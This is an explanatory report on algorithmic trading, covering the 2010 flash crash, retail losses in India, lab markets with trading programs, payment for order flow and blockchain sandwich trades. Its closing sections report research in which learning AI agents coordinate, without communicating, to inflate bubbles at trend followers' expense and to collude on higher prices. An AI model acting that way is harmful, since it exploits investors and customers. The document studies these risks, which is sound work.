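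High-frequency traders (HFTs) may further raise the cost of staying in the market for slower market makers. Suppose the best bid is 1,000.00 index points and buy orders for only 100 contracts remain at that price. HFTs expect the bid to run out, so they sell 100 contracts to those buyers and immediately offer to buy 100 at 999.75. If the selling continues, they buy the contracts back at 999.75 and, at $50 a point, make $1,250 in total. The slower market makers who bought at 1,000.00 then hold their contracts at a loss. If the selling stops, the HFTs try to buy back at 1,000.00 and break even. In their 2014 draft, Kirilenko and colleagues argued that such losses lead market makers to hold smaller positions, which leaves the market less able to absorb a large order. They had evidence that HFTs took the last contracts but did not measure how much this reduced other traders' willingness to trade.

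In the stock market, many firms' systems paused automatically when prices fell so quickly. Mary Schapiro, the SEC's chair at the time, said in a speech a year later (*Remarks Before the Investment Company Institute's General Membership Meeting*, 2011) that some firms then widened their spreads, some offered to trade less, and many withdrew completely. She considered each response rational, but together they removed liquidity exactly when the market needed it.

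Many human investors also held back, because they feared that a disaster had happened that they hadn't yet heard about. Long-term investors repeatedly told the SEC afterwards that they would have been strong buyers, given the chance. A person could easily have placed an order within the thirteen minutes, but that was perhaps too little time to find out whether doing so was wise.

Schapiro compared 2010 with a sudden fall on 28 May 1962, when specialists on the exchange floor were the main suppliers of liquidity. The specialists handled about 17% of volume and were net buyers during the fall. The Dow Jones index was down 6.3% at its lowest point, compared with 9.9% in 2010, when HFTs handled well over half of the volume and were net sellers. Unlike the HFTs, the specialists had a duty to support orderly trading. The difference may therefore be due as much to the rules as to the machines, and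 two days are too few to separate the two effects.

*High frequency trading and extreme price movements* (Brogaard, Carrion and colleagues, 2018) found that high-frequency traders (HFTs) on Nasdaq usually supplied liquidity when a single share made an extreme move, and absorbed the orders of slower traders. But when several shares made extreme moves at once, HFTs took more liquidity than they supplied. This fits the explanation based on limited holdings, since a firm that trades hundreds of shares can afford to lose money on one of them but not on all of them together.

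### Did high-frequency traders cause the crash?

Kirilenko and colleagues changed their account of high-frequency traders' (HFTs') role in the crash as they revised their study. *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Samadi and colleagues, 2011) concluded that HFTs did not trigger the crash but made it worse. The 2014 draft said that HFTs did not cause the crash but contributed to it by trading ahead of slower participants. The abstract of the published article (2017) says only that HFTs' trading pattern "did not change when prices fell".

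The 2017 finding is narrower than its wording, which seems to clear HFTs of blame. Kirilenko and colleagues measured how HFTs' holdings changed from second to second as the price moved. Normally, HFTs as a group bought about 31 more contracts in a second when the price rose by one step than when it stayed the same, and sold in the same way when it fell. During the crash this figure was about 33, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But the data are consistent with a crash figure anywhere from about 19 to 47, so the study could have missed a moderate change in behaviour.

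The slower market makers did change their behavior. They usually bought about 15 contracts in a second when the price fell by one step, but during the crash they bought only about one. Their response seems to have shifted to later seconds. HFTs also changed once the recovery began, selling as prices rose instead of buying.

A program can behave as usual and still deepen a crash. When the order book is full, selling the last 100 contracts at a given price just brings a small price change forward by a few milliseconds. When the book is nearly empty, the same behaviour can quickly push the price down several steps. The 2017 article reports that HFTs rapidly sold about 2,000 contracts shortly before the pause, just as the price fell significantly further. The 2014 draft adds that many of the HFTs' sales in the last minute of the fall were to other HFTs. This extra volume would also have increased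 the number of contracts the selling algorithm tried to sell, because its target was 9% of trading volume.

The two versions are therefore compatible. The large sell order appears to have started the crash, and ordinary high-frequency trading probably made it deeper. Neither version shows how much smaller the fall would have been without high-frequency traders.

### What happened to people's orders

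Between 2:40 and 3:00 p.m., more than 20,000 trades in over 300 shares and funds were made at prices at least 60% away from their 2:40 levels. Many came from retail customers, including some who had placed stop-loss orders. Some sold for a penny a share or less because all the real bids had gone and only stub quotes were left. Stub quotes are placeholder bids and offers set so far from the market that nobody expects them to trade, and they accounted for many of the extreme prices.

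An ordinary stop-loss order doesn't guarantee a price. If an investor owns shares trading at $40 and sets a stop at $36, her broker's system sells them for whatever it can get once the price falls to $36. That might be $35.95 a share in a normal market, but on 6 May it could have been $17 or one cent.

The exchanges agreed that evening to cancel some of the trades. According to the SEC, they cancelled those made between 2:40 and 3:00 at prices at least 60% away from the last trade at or before 2:40. For a $40 share, the cut-off was $16. If the woman's shares sold at $15, the exchange cancelled the sale and she got them back. If they sold at $17, she was left with $1,700 in cash for shares that were worth $4,000 again within minutes, which made her $2,300 worse off than if they had sold at $15.

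The person who bought from her at $17 kept the $2,300. A buyer at $15 lost a larger gain when the exchange cancelled the trade. Under the rule, the exchanges cancelled the most extreme trades but left people with losses of up to nearly 60%. The often-quoted figure of 20,000 trades counts only those that the exchanges cancelled, so it leaves out people who sold at prices 20% or 50% too low.

There is also no firm figure for what retail traders lost. In *Strengthening Our Equity Market Structure*, a speech given four months after the crash, Schapiro (2010) said that more than $2 billion in individual investors' stop-loss orders were triggered between 2:30 and 3:00 p.m. As a hypothetical illustration, she added that if all of these orders had sold at 10% below the day's closing price, the owners would have lost over $200 million. The actual losses depend on the price each order received and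 on which trades the exchanges cancelled.

People had placed their stop-loss orders assuming that a falling price reflected a fall in the company's value, but the orders were also triggered when the price fell only because there were no buyers for a few minutes. Schapiro said in 2011 that many short-term traders, who earn more when prices and volumes swing, had a very profitable day.

### Later disruptions

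For a time the 2010 crash looked like an isolated event. Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues (2017) write in *‘Flash Crash’*, a summary of their article for general readers, that a "flash rally" in US government bonds on 15 October 2014 revived concern. The problem was therefore not confined to shares or to falling prices.

On 24 August 2015 US shares opened sharply lower after fears about the Chinese economy set off selling around the world. According to an SEC study quoted by The Trade, more than 20% of S&P 500 companies and more than 40% of those in the Nasdaq 100 fell at least 10% below the previous day's close in the first 15 minutes of trading. Unlike in 2010, bad news justified some of the fall, but much of it reversed within hours.

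Exchange-traded products, which are funds whose shares trade on an exchange, were hit particularly hard. A market maker normally prices these shares by adding up the value of what the fund owns, but that morning some traded far below that value. InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide* reported that rules introduced after 2010 halted trading 1,058 times in 327 of these products and 220 times in everything else, but 80% of exchange-traded products had no halts.

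One possible reason was that many shares on the New York Stock Exchange opened late. Staff were opening them by hand while trying to make sense of unpredictable quotes, and until a share opened, nobody could be sure what a fund that owned it was worth. Slow human work may therefore have added to the disorder. The late openings can't be the whole explanation, because a large fund that tracked the Nasdaq 100 was also extremely volatile, even though every Nasdaq share opened on time.

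Stop-loss orders again failed to protect investors from large losses. One investor interviewed by InvestmentNews had set them to sell after a 15% fall, but prices dropped so fast that the sales locked in losses of about 30%. By midday most prices had returned to roughly their levels before the opening. Many sellers had also used market orders, which accept whatever price is available, and FA Magazine reported that the SEC found these orders added to the excess of selling. Retail traders may therefore have contributed to their own losses, since each triggered stop-loss order could push the price low enough to trigger the next one.

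Market participants disagree about how much blame stop orders deserve. The New York Stock Exchange proposed to stop accepting them, although brokers' own systems held most of them. CFA Institute's *Did Investor Stop Orders or Liquidity Disincentives Cause Aug ’15 Flash Crash?* (2016) reports that Dennis Dick, a professional trader, told an SEC advisory committee that stop orders were a symptom. He argued that the underlying problem was that large trading firms filled retail orders privately, often for a hundredth of a cent better than the best public price, which gave other investors less reason to post bids on the exchanges, where they are most needed in a crash. An executive at Citadel Securities, a market-making firm, replied that he disagreed with almost all of this, and the economist Maureen O'Hara pointed to disappointing results when Canada required larger price improvements. Fund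 managers on the committee were more sympathetic to Dick.

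## Profits and losses of people who trade against algorithms

People who sold at the bottom of a flash crash lost money because the market had briefly stopped working. It is much harder to tell why someone lost money on an ordinary day. Programs take the other side of many people's trades, but active traders have long tended to lose money, so a loss to a program doesn't show that the program caused it.

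Suppose a man pays ₹100 for an option that expires worthless, and a program sold it to him. If a person would otherwise have sold him the same option for ₹96, the program cost him ₹4. If a person would have charged ₹103, the program saved him ₹3. Either way, nearly all of his loss comes from having bought the option. If nobody had offered him one at a price he liked, he would have kept the whole ₹100. The program's effect is the difference between what he earned and what he would have earned without it, and no exchange can record the second amount.

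### Who gains when traders lose

A futures contract or an option is a bet between two sides. If the price moves ₹50 in the buyer's favour, the seller loses ₹50. Everyone's results therefore add up to zero before costs, and to less than zero after brokerage, exchange fees and taxes. Individuals as a group can profit from these contracts only if some other group loses.

Shares are different because companies earn money for their owners. Suppose Ann, Ben and Carla each own one share worth $100, and over a year each share rises to $107 and then pays a $1 dividend. Ann does nothing and ends with $108. Ben panics and sells his share to Carla at $98, then buys it back at $103, so he ends with $103 and she ends with $113. Together they have $324, the same as if nobody had traded. The trading moved $5 from Ben to Carla and didn't affect Ann, and the result would be the same if Carla were a program.

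Long-term investors can gain in a market where most active traders lose. They rarely pay the spread, and it is smaller when trading programs compete to narrow it. Active traders' results are weak evidence of how pension savers or index fund holders have done.

### Individual traders in India

The most detailed recent figures on people's losses come from India, where millions of individuals trade futures and options on shares and share indices. *Profitability of Individual Traders in the Equity Derivatives Segment (FY25–FY26)* (Patankar and Rath, 2026), written by two officials at the markets regulator, the Securities and Exchange Board of India (SEBI), adds up the results of every group of traders on the country's two main exchanges. Individuals lost ₹72,243 crore in the year to March 2026. A crore is 10 million, so this is about ₹722 billion, or roughly $8 billion.

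| Profit or loss before costs, in ₹ crore | Year to March 2025 | Year to March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Individuals | −97,882 | −72,243 |
| Proprietary firms, which trade their own money | +45,955 | +44,483 |
| Foreign portfolio investors | +31,085 | +13,896 |
| Companies, trusts and others | +10,392 | +8,092 |
| Mutual funds | +5,613 | +2,595 |
| Partnerships | +4,737 | +2,953 |
| Other domestic institutions | +101 | +225 |

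Individuals were the only group to lose money in either year, and their losses equal everyone else's combined profits, apart from rounding.

Patankar and Rath used the records of 15 brokers, whose clients make up about 90% of individual traders, to measure results after costs. In this sample, 87.7% of people lost money in the year to March 2026, down from 90.9% the year before. Their combined net loss was ₹91,685 crore, or ₹1.17 lakh per trader. By comparison, about three quarters of those whose income was known had declared less than ₹5 lakh a year. Brokerage, fees and taxes came to about ₹25,000 crore, so more than a quarter of the net loss did not go to other traders. Even before these costs, 82.1% of people lost money.

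About 23% of the people who lost money lost more than ₹1 lakh each, and together they accounted for 90% of the total losses. Trading on a larger scale did not help much, as the 20 individuals with the highest turnover together lost ₹77 crore before costs.

The number of people actively trading fell by 18%, from 10.62 million to 8.75 million, the first annual decline since 2015–16. About 4.57 million of the previous year's traders dropped out, while 2.08 million people traded for the first time and about 600,000 returned after a break. The decline followed tighter rules from SEBI and a higher transaction tax, though it had begun before either took effect.

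Most of those who left had traded very little. In the broker sample, the number of people who traded less than ₹10,000 in a year fell by 37%, while the number who traded between ₹1 crore and ₹10 crore rose by 1%. Despite the departures, individuals' share of turnover in index options, by far their favourite product, rose from 33% in the spring of 2021 to 38% in early 2026. The lower loss rate is hard to interpret because it may have improved through better trading or through the departure of many of the people most likely to lose. The average net loss per remaining trader rose by about 2%.

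### Did algorithms cause these losses?

Over the two years combined, proprietary firms and foreign investors made ₹135,417 crore before costs. Those that used algorithms, which Patankar and Rath class as "algo entities", made ₹134,141 crore of it, or 99%.

An algo entity is any trader that sent at least one algorithmic order during the year, so a fund's entire profit would count even if the fund had used an algorithm only once. The 99% figure therefore shows which firms earned the money, but not whether they earned it through algorithmic trading.

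Individuals who met the same definition lost ₹51,728 crore over the two years. That was about 30% of all individuals' losses, although only 15% of individuals met the definition in the second year. These losses may not show how people fare when they choose to trade with algorithms, because many in this group may never have chosen to use one. If a customer hasn't closed a day trade by about 3:20 p.m., the broker's system may close it automatically, and the exchange may record the order as algorithmic. The published totals don't separate these customers from people who ran trading programs.

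The 87.7% loss rate doesn't prove that individuals were treated unfairly, but the sizes of their gains and losses show that they lost heavily to other groups. An option bought shortly before it expires usually ends up worthless but occasionally pays many times its price, so most buyers could lose even if every price were fair. The 87.7% who lost money lost ₹1.47 lakh on average, so the other 12.3% would have needed to make about ₹10.5 lakh each for gains and losses to balance. They made ₹1.22 lakh on average, and costs explain only part of the shortfall.

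Shareholders may have accepted some of those losses as the cost of insurance, by buying options that pay out if the market falls, but this can't explain most of the total. Of the people who traded over the two years, 35% owned no shares or share funds at the end of the period, and 78% owned less than ₹1 lakh's worth. That 78% bore 70% of the losses.

High loss rates are also common elsewhere. Patankar and Rath cite a European review in which 74–89% of retail accounts lost money on contracts for difference, which are leveraged bets on price changes. In Brazil, 97% of the people who day-traded index futures for more than 300 days lost money. A US study published in 2003, when the New York Stock Exchange was only just automating the entry of quotes, found that about 67% of day traders lost money. The products and periods differ too much for a direct comparison, but high loss rates evidently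 predate today's algorithms.

Algorithms could have considerably raised or lowered the amount people lost without changing the share of traders who lost money. Someone who would have lost ₹1 lakh to other people, but loses ₹1.2 lakh because of faster programs, counts as one loser either way.

Part of the firms' profit also pays for a service. Proprietary firms account for about 60% of turnover, and Patankar and Rath credit them with narrower spreads and a steady supply of quotes. Without these firms, individuals might pay more for each trade, or might trade less and lose less. The ten most active firms made nearly three quarters of all proprietary profits, so stronger competition might lower the price of the service, but the figures aren't enough to estimate by how much.

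Patankar and Rath call their analysis descriptive and don't claim to show causes. To measure the effect of algorithms, they would need to know who took the other side of each individual's trades and what price the individual would have got from someone else. The totals also don't show whether algorithms offered individuals better or worse prices than they offered each other.

### Losses from people's own decisions

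Trading records from Denmark show one way people lose money through their own choices. The Copenhagen stock exchange labels every trading account as human or algorithmic. *Human vs. Machine* (Liaudinskas, 2019) uses two years of the exchange's records to compare the most active professional day traders of both kinds.

The human traders showed a strong disposition effect, the tendency to sell shares that have risen and keep shares that have fallen. A trader with one share up €5 and another down €5 sells the first to enjoy the gain and keeps the second to avoid admitting a mistake. The algorithms showed almost no such tendency. Among people, the size of the effect varied with the weather, which suggests that it was not a deliberate strategy.

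Liaudinskas compared human and algorithmic traders by calculating what each would have gained or lost if they had stopped trading at some point in the day and held their positions for the next eight trading hours. On average, the humans would have lost €435 and the algorithms would have gained €259. Faster execution can't explain this gap, since the comparison assumes no trading during the eight hours. The algorithms seem to have been better at choosing what to hold. The humans would have done better if they had first sold all their losing positions.

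These traders were professionals, and amateurs may behave differently. Still, the results suggest that an algorithm can profit from a person who would have lost money anyway. When someone sells a rising share too early, the buyer gains, and if no algorithm buys it, a more patient person may.

### Experiments with people and programs

Laboratory markets provide the missing comparison, because a researcher can run the same market with and without a trading program. The researcher also sets what each share is worth to each trader, and so can measure exactly what everyone gains.

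Das, Hanson and colleagues at IBM were the first to let people trade against software in a continuous double auction (*Agent-Human Interactions in the Continuous Double Auction*, 2001). Each session had six people and six programs, split evenly between buyers and sellers. Buyers had private values and sellers had private costs, as in the later *Speed traps* experiments. People earned about 20% less than the programs, according to a survey of the field, *Algorithmic trading in experimental markets with human traders* (Bao, Nekrasova and colleagues, 2022). This surprised Das and colleagues, because people and programs had each come close to perfect efficiency when trading only among themselves.

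The 20% gap overstates what the programs cost people. Suppose everyone would earn 100 in an all-human market, and adding programs doesn't change the total. With a 20% gap, each program earns about 111 and each person earns about 89, which is 11% less than in the all-human market.

The gap also depends on the program. *Agent-Human Interactions in the Continuous Double Auction, Redux*, a replication, reported that a program called GDX did significantly better against people than one of IBM's original strategies did. *Human-Agent Auction Interactions* (De Luca and Cliff, 2011) then reported that a newer design dominated. Bao and colleagues describe an experiment by Feldman and Friedman in which programs usually earned more than people, but people sometimes lost less during crashes.

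### Programs that take offers and programs that make them

In *Algorithmic Trading, Price Efficiency and Welfare*, Corgnet, DeSantis and Siemroth (2023) ran 600 short markets with 220 participants. Each market had eight traders, one of whom started with three times as many shares as the others. The researchers compared markets in which all eight traders were people with markets in which a program played the trader with the most shares.

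A share was worth either 20 or 80 units, with equal probability, and five of the traders valued it at 10 units more than the rest did. Each time one of these five bought a share from one of the other traders, the buyer and seller gained a combined 10 units. At most 20 shares could change hands this way, so trading could create up to 200 units in each market. About halfway through the 100-second session, a news announcement revealed whether the share was worth 20 or 80 units.

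Corgnet and colleagues tested two programs. The aggressive one never posted a price but accepted any offer that would earn it a profit. If a person was still bidding 50 when bad news cut the value to 20, the program sold to them at once and made 30. The passive program acted as a market maker. It started with prices five units above and below its estimate of the value and moved them closer to the estimate if people offered better prices.

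| | People only | With the aggressive program | With the passive program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of possible gains achieved | 35% | 43% | 60% |
| Trades at prices that could benefit both sides | 51% | 65% | 75% |
| Average spread, in units | about 21 | about 23 | close to zero |
| Change in the combined earnings of the seven smaller traders, in units | – | −86 | +2 |

The aggressive program took money from people without reliably creating any, since the difference between 35% and 43% could be due to chance. Corgnet and colleagues describe the fall in human earnings as 2%, but that is 2% of a total that includes the cash and shares people started with. The loss of 86 units is large compared with the 200 that trading could create.

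The passive program created gains but kept nearly all of them. People were no better or worse off, even though the spread had almost disappeared. This may be because the program replaced a human trader whose mistakes the other people had been profiting from. Researchers who use market data can usually see spreads but not what trades are worth to people. Narrower spreads are good evidence that trading has become cheaper, but they don't prove that the people in the market earn more.

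The aggressive program's profits were 49% higher than the passive one's, so a firm that cared only about profit would choose the aggressive program, even though it was worse for everyone else.

Participants with low scores on a short reasoning test earned more in markets with a trading program than in all-human markets, while high scorers earned less. The median high scorer earned 15% more than the median low scorer in all-human markets, but only 6% more in markets with a program. Corgnet and colleagues had predicted this, because programs keep prices closer to what shares are worth, which gives high scorers fewer chances to profit from other people's errors.

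Programs can also profit by trading in two markets at once. In *Arbitrage bots in experimental asset markets* (Angerer, Neugebauer and Shachat, 2023), groups of eight or nine people traded two shares, A and B, over ten periods. Share B always paid 24 units more per period than share A, so with five periods left it should have cost 120 more. Suppose that, at that point, one person offered to sell A for 100 and another offered to buy B for 235. A program could buy A and sell B, collecting 135. It would then owe 120 more in dividends on B than it received on A, and keep 15 whatever happened.

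Everyone valued the shares equally, so trading could not create any overall gains, and every unit a robot made came from a person. A fast robot that seized profitable opportunities immediately earned 993 units on average. A slow one, which waited until people had taken four more actions, earned 329. A third robot, which also posted its own offers, earned 1,220. Each person started with cash and shares worth 4,180 units. Averaged across the whole group, people lost between about 1% and 3% of that to the robots.

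The robots also made the two shares' prices more consistent with each other. The average error in their relative price fell from 32% without a robot to about 18% with either the fast or the slow one, and to 9.5% with the one that posted offers. Only the robot that posted offers also brought prices closer to what the shares were worth. The slow robot corrected relative prices about as well as the fast one while taking a third as much money from people.

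Angerer and colleagues found no sign that the robots hurt any group of people more than others, whether grouped by reasoning score, gender, attitude to risk or trading habits. Trading habits affected earnings far more than the robots did. People who repeatedly bought and sold within the same period earned much less, and so did people who mostly accepted other people's offers, whether or not a robot was present. Individual earnings varied so widely that a cost of 1% to 3% would be almost impossible to spot in real trading records, where nobody can rerun the market without the robot.

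The passive program in the first experiment and the offer-posting robot in the second both supplied liquidity, but only the robot left people poorer. The main difference is that trading in the first experiment could create gains by moving shares to the people who valued them most, and the program could profit from helping with that. Trading in the second created no gains, so the robot could profit only at other traders' expense. Indian index options are closer to the second market, at least for people who buy them as a bet and not as insurance.

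### What people know about the program

Corgnet and colleagues told participants that a computer was playing the large trader but didn't explain how it worked, since real trading firms keep their code secret. Participants had to learn from experience. Markets with the aggressive program had about 3.3 trades within a second of the news, compared with 0.8 in all-human markets, and almost all the extra trades were at the expense of people who had left old offers standing. The difference shrank in later rounds as people learned to avoid these trades. Someone trading against such a program for the first time may therefore lose more than someone who does so every day, provided the program doesn't adapt.

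In markets with a program, people who said they disliked robots made more mistakes and earned less than similar people in all-human markets. Corgnet and colleagues had expected this because they thought anxiety impairs thinking, but they didn't measure anxiety during trading. If anxiety is the cause, a program's presence alone can reduce what people earn.

Merely announcing that a program might be present has had mixed effects. Angerer and colleagues told participants in some all-human sessions that a computer might take part, and found no significant change. Bao and colleagues describe an experiment by Grossklags and Schmidt in which an arbitrage program made prices less accurate when nobody knew about it, but not when the researchers had announced it. In another experiment, by Akiyama and colleagues, one person traded with five programs and knew that they would always trade at the share's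 true value. That person made smaller pricing errors than people in groups of six, apparently because they didn't have to guess what the others would do. To be useful, a warning may therefore have to include what the program does, though the last two results concern prices, not earnings.

### When people have programs of their own

In all of these experiments the researchers owned the programs, so the programs' profits left the group of participants. If participants own the programs, the profits stay within the group, and the question is which participants gain.

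*Humans in charge of trading robots* (Asparouhova, Bossaerts and colleagues, 2024) tested this with 137 students in Melbourne. The study is separate from the same researchers' earlier work on trading robots. Participants traded a share that paid random dividends over 15 periods. In four sessions they could only trade by hand. In the other 13 they could also launch simple robots, which again either posted prices or accepted other people's. Some groups could stop a robot at any time, some had to let it run until the end of the period, and some paid a penalty if they didn't launch one quickly.

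All the money in the market came from the starting cash and the dividends, so robots could not raise average earnings. There was little sign that they concentrated earnings in fewer hands. The Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone ends up with the same amount and 1 when one person has everything, averaged 0.163 with robots and 0.145 without. The difference could be due to chance, although with only 17 sessions the study could easily have missed a moderate increase in inequality.

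In the sessions with robots, prices strayed as far from the share's true value as in the manual sessions, and spreads were wider for the first ten periods. Asparouhova and colleagues think spreads were wider because people set their robots cautiously while they were still working out what everyone else's robots would do.

Among participants who placed similar numbers of orders, those who launched more trading robots earned more, but those who left a larger share of their trading to robots earned less. The highest earners tended to use robots for some trades and their own judgement for others. This may mean that the combination works well, or only that people who know when to launch a robot are also better at trading by hand. Separating these explanations would require an experiment that randomly assigns who gets a robot and how much they may use it.

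## How algorithms recognise people and treat them differently

An agent treats people differently when it infers that a counterparty is a person, or behaves like one, and changes its terms as a result, for better or worse. A trader who loses money to a program has not necessarily been treated differently, because the program may have offered every customer the same price.

Rules that apply equally to everyone can also hurt people. In the order book described earlier, fast programs can take all 300 shares available at 100.01, so a person who clicks a second later pays 100.03. A slow program would pay 100.03 too. But a trading firm treats people differently if it charges 100.007 to customers of a phone-app broker and 100.01 to everyone else. Slowing the market down could help the late buyer, but it wouldn't stop a firm from setting prices by customer.

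### Better prices for retail orders

The best-known case of differential treatment in US share trading favours people. Brokers send most of their individual customers' immediate orders to wholesalers, trading firms that fill the orders themselves instead of passing them to an exchange. Many wholesalers pay the brokers for these orders, which is called payment for order flow.

They pay because individuals rarely know that a price is about to move, so trading with them involves little adverse selection. In the earlier break-even calculation, half the spread had to be one cent if one customer in ten was informed, but 0.2 cents is enough if only one in fifty is.

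Suppose a share's midpoint is 100.00 and the lowest public offer is 100.01. A woman orders 100 shares through an app, and the wholesaler sells them to her at 100.007. The 0.3 cents a share that she saves compared with the public offer is called price improvement. The cent she would have paid above the midpoint on an exchange now divides up as follows:

| | Cents per share | On 100 shares |
|---|---|---|
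| Price improvement for the customer | 0.3 | $0.30 |
| Payment to her broker | 0.2 | $0.20 |
| Wholesaler's expected loss to informed customers | 0.2 | $0.20 |
| Left for the wholesaler's costs and profit | 0.3 | $0.30 |

The broker chooses the wholesaler, and the wholesaler's payment to the broker comes out of the same money as the customer's saving. This is a conflict of interest, but it doesn't seem to be the main reason some customers get worse prices than others. For *The “Actual Retail Price” of Equity Trades* (2022), Schwarz, Barber and colleagues placed about 85,000 market orders at the same moments through six accounts at five brokers. Buying a share and selling it again cost 0.07% on average in the cheapest account and 0.46% in the most expensive, or $7 and $46 on a $10,000 holding. Wholesalers gave different brokers different prices for the same trades, and the payments to brokers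 could not explain the gap. Retail customers as a group may therefore get better than the public price, while some do much better than others.

### The effect on everyone else's prices

Price improvement is how much better a customer's price was than the public price on an exchange. But if wholesalers take the harmless orders, the exchange is left with a higher proportion of informed traders, and the public price gets worse.

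The same break-even formula shows how large this effect could be. Suppose 40 of every 100 trades come from individuals with no special information, and 10 of the other 60 come from informed traders. If everyone trades on the exchange, one trade in ten is informed and half the spread is 1 cent. If the 40 individual trades go to wholesalers, one in six of the remaining trades is informed, and half the spread rises to 1.67 cents. A wholesaler can then advertise a price half a cent better than the exchange's and still charge individuals 1.17 cents, more than the 1 cent they would have paid if everyone had stayed on the exchange.

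However, a wholesaler that serves only uninformed customers has almost no adverse selection costs, so individuals would pay far less than one cent if wholesalers competed hard. In this example, the effect on retail traders depends on competition among wholesalers, while pension funds and other investors who use the exchange lose either way. Someone who trades on a phone and also saves for a pension could gain on their trades but lose on their pension.

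The trader Dennis Dick made essentially this argument about the disruption of August 2015. The Citadel Securities executive who disagreed with him worked for one of the largest wholesalers. The example assumes that market makers just break even and that individuals' orders would otherwise all reach the exchange. Neither assumption is quite true, so the example shows how the harm could arise but not how large it is.

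### Sandwich trades on blockchains

A blockchain is a shared record of transactions kept by many computers. On public blockchains such as Ethereum, a transaction is often visible to anyone before it takes effect, and a trader can pay to have another transaction placed ahead of it. *Flash Boys 2.0* (Daian et al., 2019) documented bots that bid against each other in fees to get ahead of other people's trades.

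A bot that sees an order early can profit from it with a sandwich trade, buying just before the victim and selling just after. Many blockchain exchanges use a pool of two assets instead of an order book. In a pool of dollars and tokens, the price is set by a rule that the number of dollars multiplied by the number of tokens must stay the same after each trade.

Suppose a pool holds a million of each, and a man wants to spend $10,000 on tokens. His app quotes him 9,901 tokens. Because prices can move while he waits, he agrees to accept up to 2% fewer, or at least 9,703. A bot reads the order, including the limit, and trades around it:

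| Step | Dollars in pool | Tokens in pool | What the trader receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | – |
| Bot spends $10,000 | 1,010,000 | 990,099 | 9,901 tokens |
| Victim spends $10,000 | 1,020,000 | 980,392 | 9,707 tokens |
| Bot sells its 9,901 tokens | 1,009,802 | 990,293 | $10,198 |

The bot makes $198 before fees. The victim gets 194 fewer tokens than he was quoted, worth about $198 at the final price. Nothing seems wrong to him, because the trade went through within the limit he set. If he had set a limit of only 0.5%, the bot could have spent only about $2,500 without making his order fail, and would have earned about $50. But a tight limit also makes an order more likely to fail when the price moves for ordinary reasons.

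*Quantifying Blockchain Extractable Value* (Qin, Zhou and Gervais, 2021) counted about 750,000 sandwich trades on Ethereum between December 2018 and August 2021. The bots made about $174 million from them, or roughly $230 per trade.

The bot sets the terms for each order according to how much worse a price the trader will accept. It doesn't need to detect whether the order came from a person, and it would treat a program with an equally generous limit the same way. Unlike the winner of a latency race, the bot creates the bad price that the victim pays.

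### Learning people's habits

A learning agent can find a profitable strategy by trial and error, whereas a programmer has to think of the sandwich trade before a bot can carry it out. *AI Trading in Financial Markets* (Goldstein, 2026) describes a common learning method called Q-learning, in which the agent keeps a table of estimated payoffs for each action in each situation. The agent usually takes the action with the highest estimate, sometimes tries another, and adjusts the estimate for the action it took after seeing the result.

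Suppose a program sells shares at either one or two cents above the midpoint, and people who see a share rising tend to buy it without comparing prices. The program's estimate for charging two cents after a rise starts at one cent. If it gives each new result a weight of 10%, and we ignore the value of future trades, its estimate after one sale is

0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 2 = 1.1 cents.

After ten such sales the estimate is about 1.65 cents, and the program charges two cents whenever the price has just risen. Its table contains nothing about people. If more than half of the buyers refused to buy at two cents, the estimate would drop below one cent and the program would return to the lower price. The habit costs people money only because they keep to it when the terms get worse. The Danish day traders who sold winning shares too early and kept losing ones had a similar habit, though nobody has shown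 that the algorithms they traded with had learned it.

In *Artificial Intelligence and the Brave New World in Finance*, the economist Brunnermeier (2026) uses the term "asymmetric understanding" for a situation in which agents can learn how people think and respond, while people may be unable to interpret or predict what the agents do. This differs from one trader knowing a fact that another doesn't, because both traders would understand the fact if they heard it. He compares it to AlphaGo, a program that in 2016 played a move in the board game Go that professional commentators at first took for a mistake. Brunnermeier presents asymmetric understanding as an adverse scenario to prepare for, but thinks the advantages of AI in finance probably outweigh the risks.

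### Bubbles aimed at trend followers

Buying assets that have recently risen in price is one of the most predictable habits in markets. In *Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning*, Dou (2026) presents work with Goldstein and Yan Ji on how AI speculators could use this habit. Their model has a few speculators who learn early about changes in an asset's value, investors who follow the trend, and arbitrageurs who trade against wrong prices but have limited means to do so.

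Suppose, using invented numbers, that good news raises a share's value from $100 to $105. Speculators who simply compete buy at an average of $103, push the price to $105 and make $2 a share. If they instead keep buying, paying $104 on average, the rising price attracts trend followers, who push it up to $112. The speculators sell to them at an average of $109 as the price falls back, and make $5 a share. The trend followers are left with shares that cost them $109 and are worth $105. The same scheme works in reverse after bad news.

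Several speculators would find this hard to coordinate. Once the price reaches $112, each would rather sell immediately than wait for the others, and if they all expect this, none will help build the bubble. Threatening to punish anyone who sells early doesn't help much, because if no large bubble forms, the others have little profit to withhold.

Dou reports that in simulations, AI speculators got around both problems without communicating, by learning rules based on price triggers. In the simpler collusion that the same researchers studied earlier, each agent holds back as long as the price stays within a certain range, and the others trade aggressively if it leaves that range. The rules that support a bubble are more complex because they have to cover both the building up and the selling off.

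The result depends on strong trend following and on agents having a planning module that estimates how today's trades will affect tomorrow's market. According to Goldstein, agents that only react to past results did not behave this way. The result also depends on informed speculators being few and arbitrageurs being unable to fully correct the price.

The basic idea long predates learning agents. *Learning AI Agents, Market Makers, and Stress in Automated Markets* (2026) credits De Long, Shleifer, Summers and Waldmann with showing that rational speculators may amplify the trades of trend followers, and derives a similar effect for agents trading against a blockchain-style pool. The Wharton result adds that several agents can coordinate on such a scheme without being told to.

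Goldstein argues that these simulations are quite credible evidence about real markets because the agents, unlike people in a laboratory, don't know they are in an experiment. Even so, the rest of the simulated market has to resemble a real one. Real trend followers might stop buying after a few losses, and a profitable bubble could attract arbitrageurs with more money. Nobody has been able to check, since researchers have no data on which traders use which algorithms. The simulated agents exploit a habit that many people have, and they would also exploit a program with the same habit, such as a trend-following fund that runs on software.

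### How pricing programs learn to collude

Agents can also coordinate to charge higher prices. Suppose two shops sell the same item, which costs them $1, to a total of 100 customers a day. At $2, each shop sells to 50 customers and makes $50 a day. If one of them cuts its price to $1.90, it gets all 100 customers and makes $90 that day. But if the other shop responds with a ten-day price war at $1.10, the first shop makes only $5 a day. Over the eleven days it makes $140, compared with $550 if it had kept its price at $2.

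Calvano and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, simulated Q-learning programs that set prices against each other. The programs learned to keep prices above the competitive level by punishing each other's price cuts, although nobody had programmed them to do this and they could not communicate. Customers pay more whether or not the programs know anything about them, but this isn't differential treatment, since all customers face the same high price.

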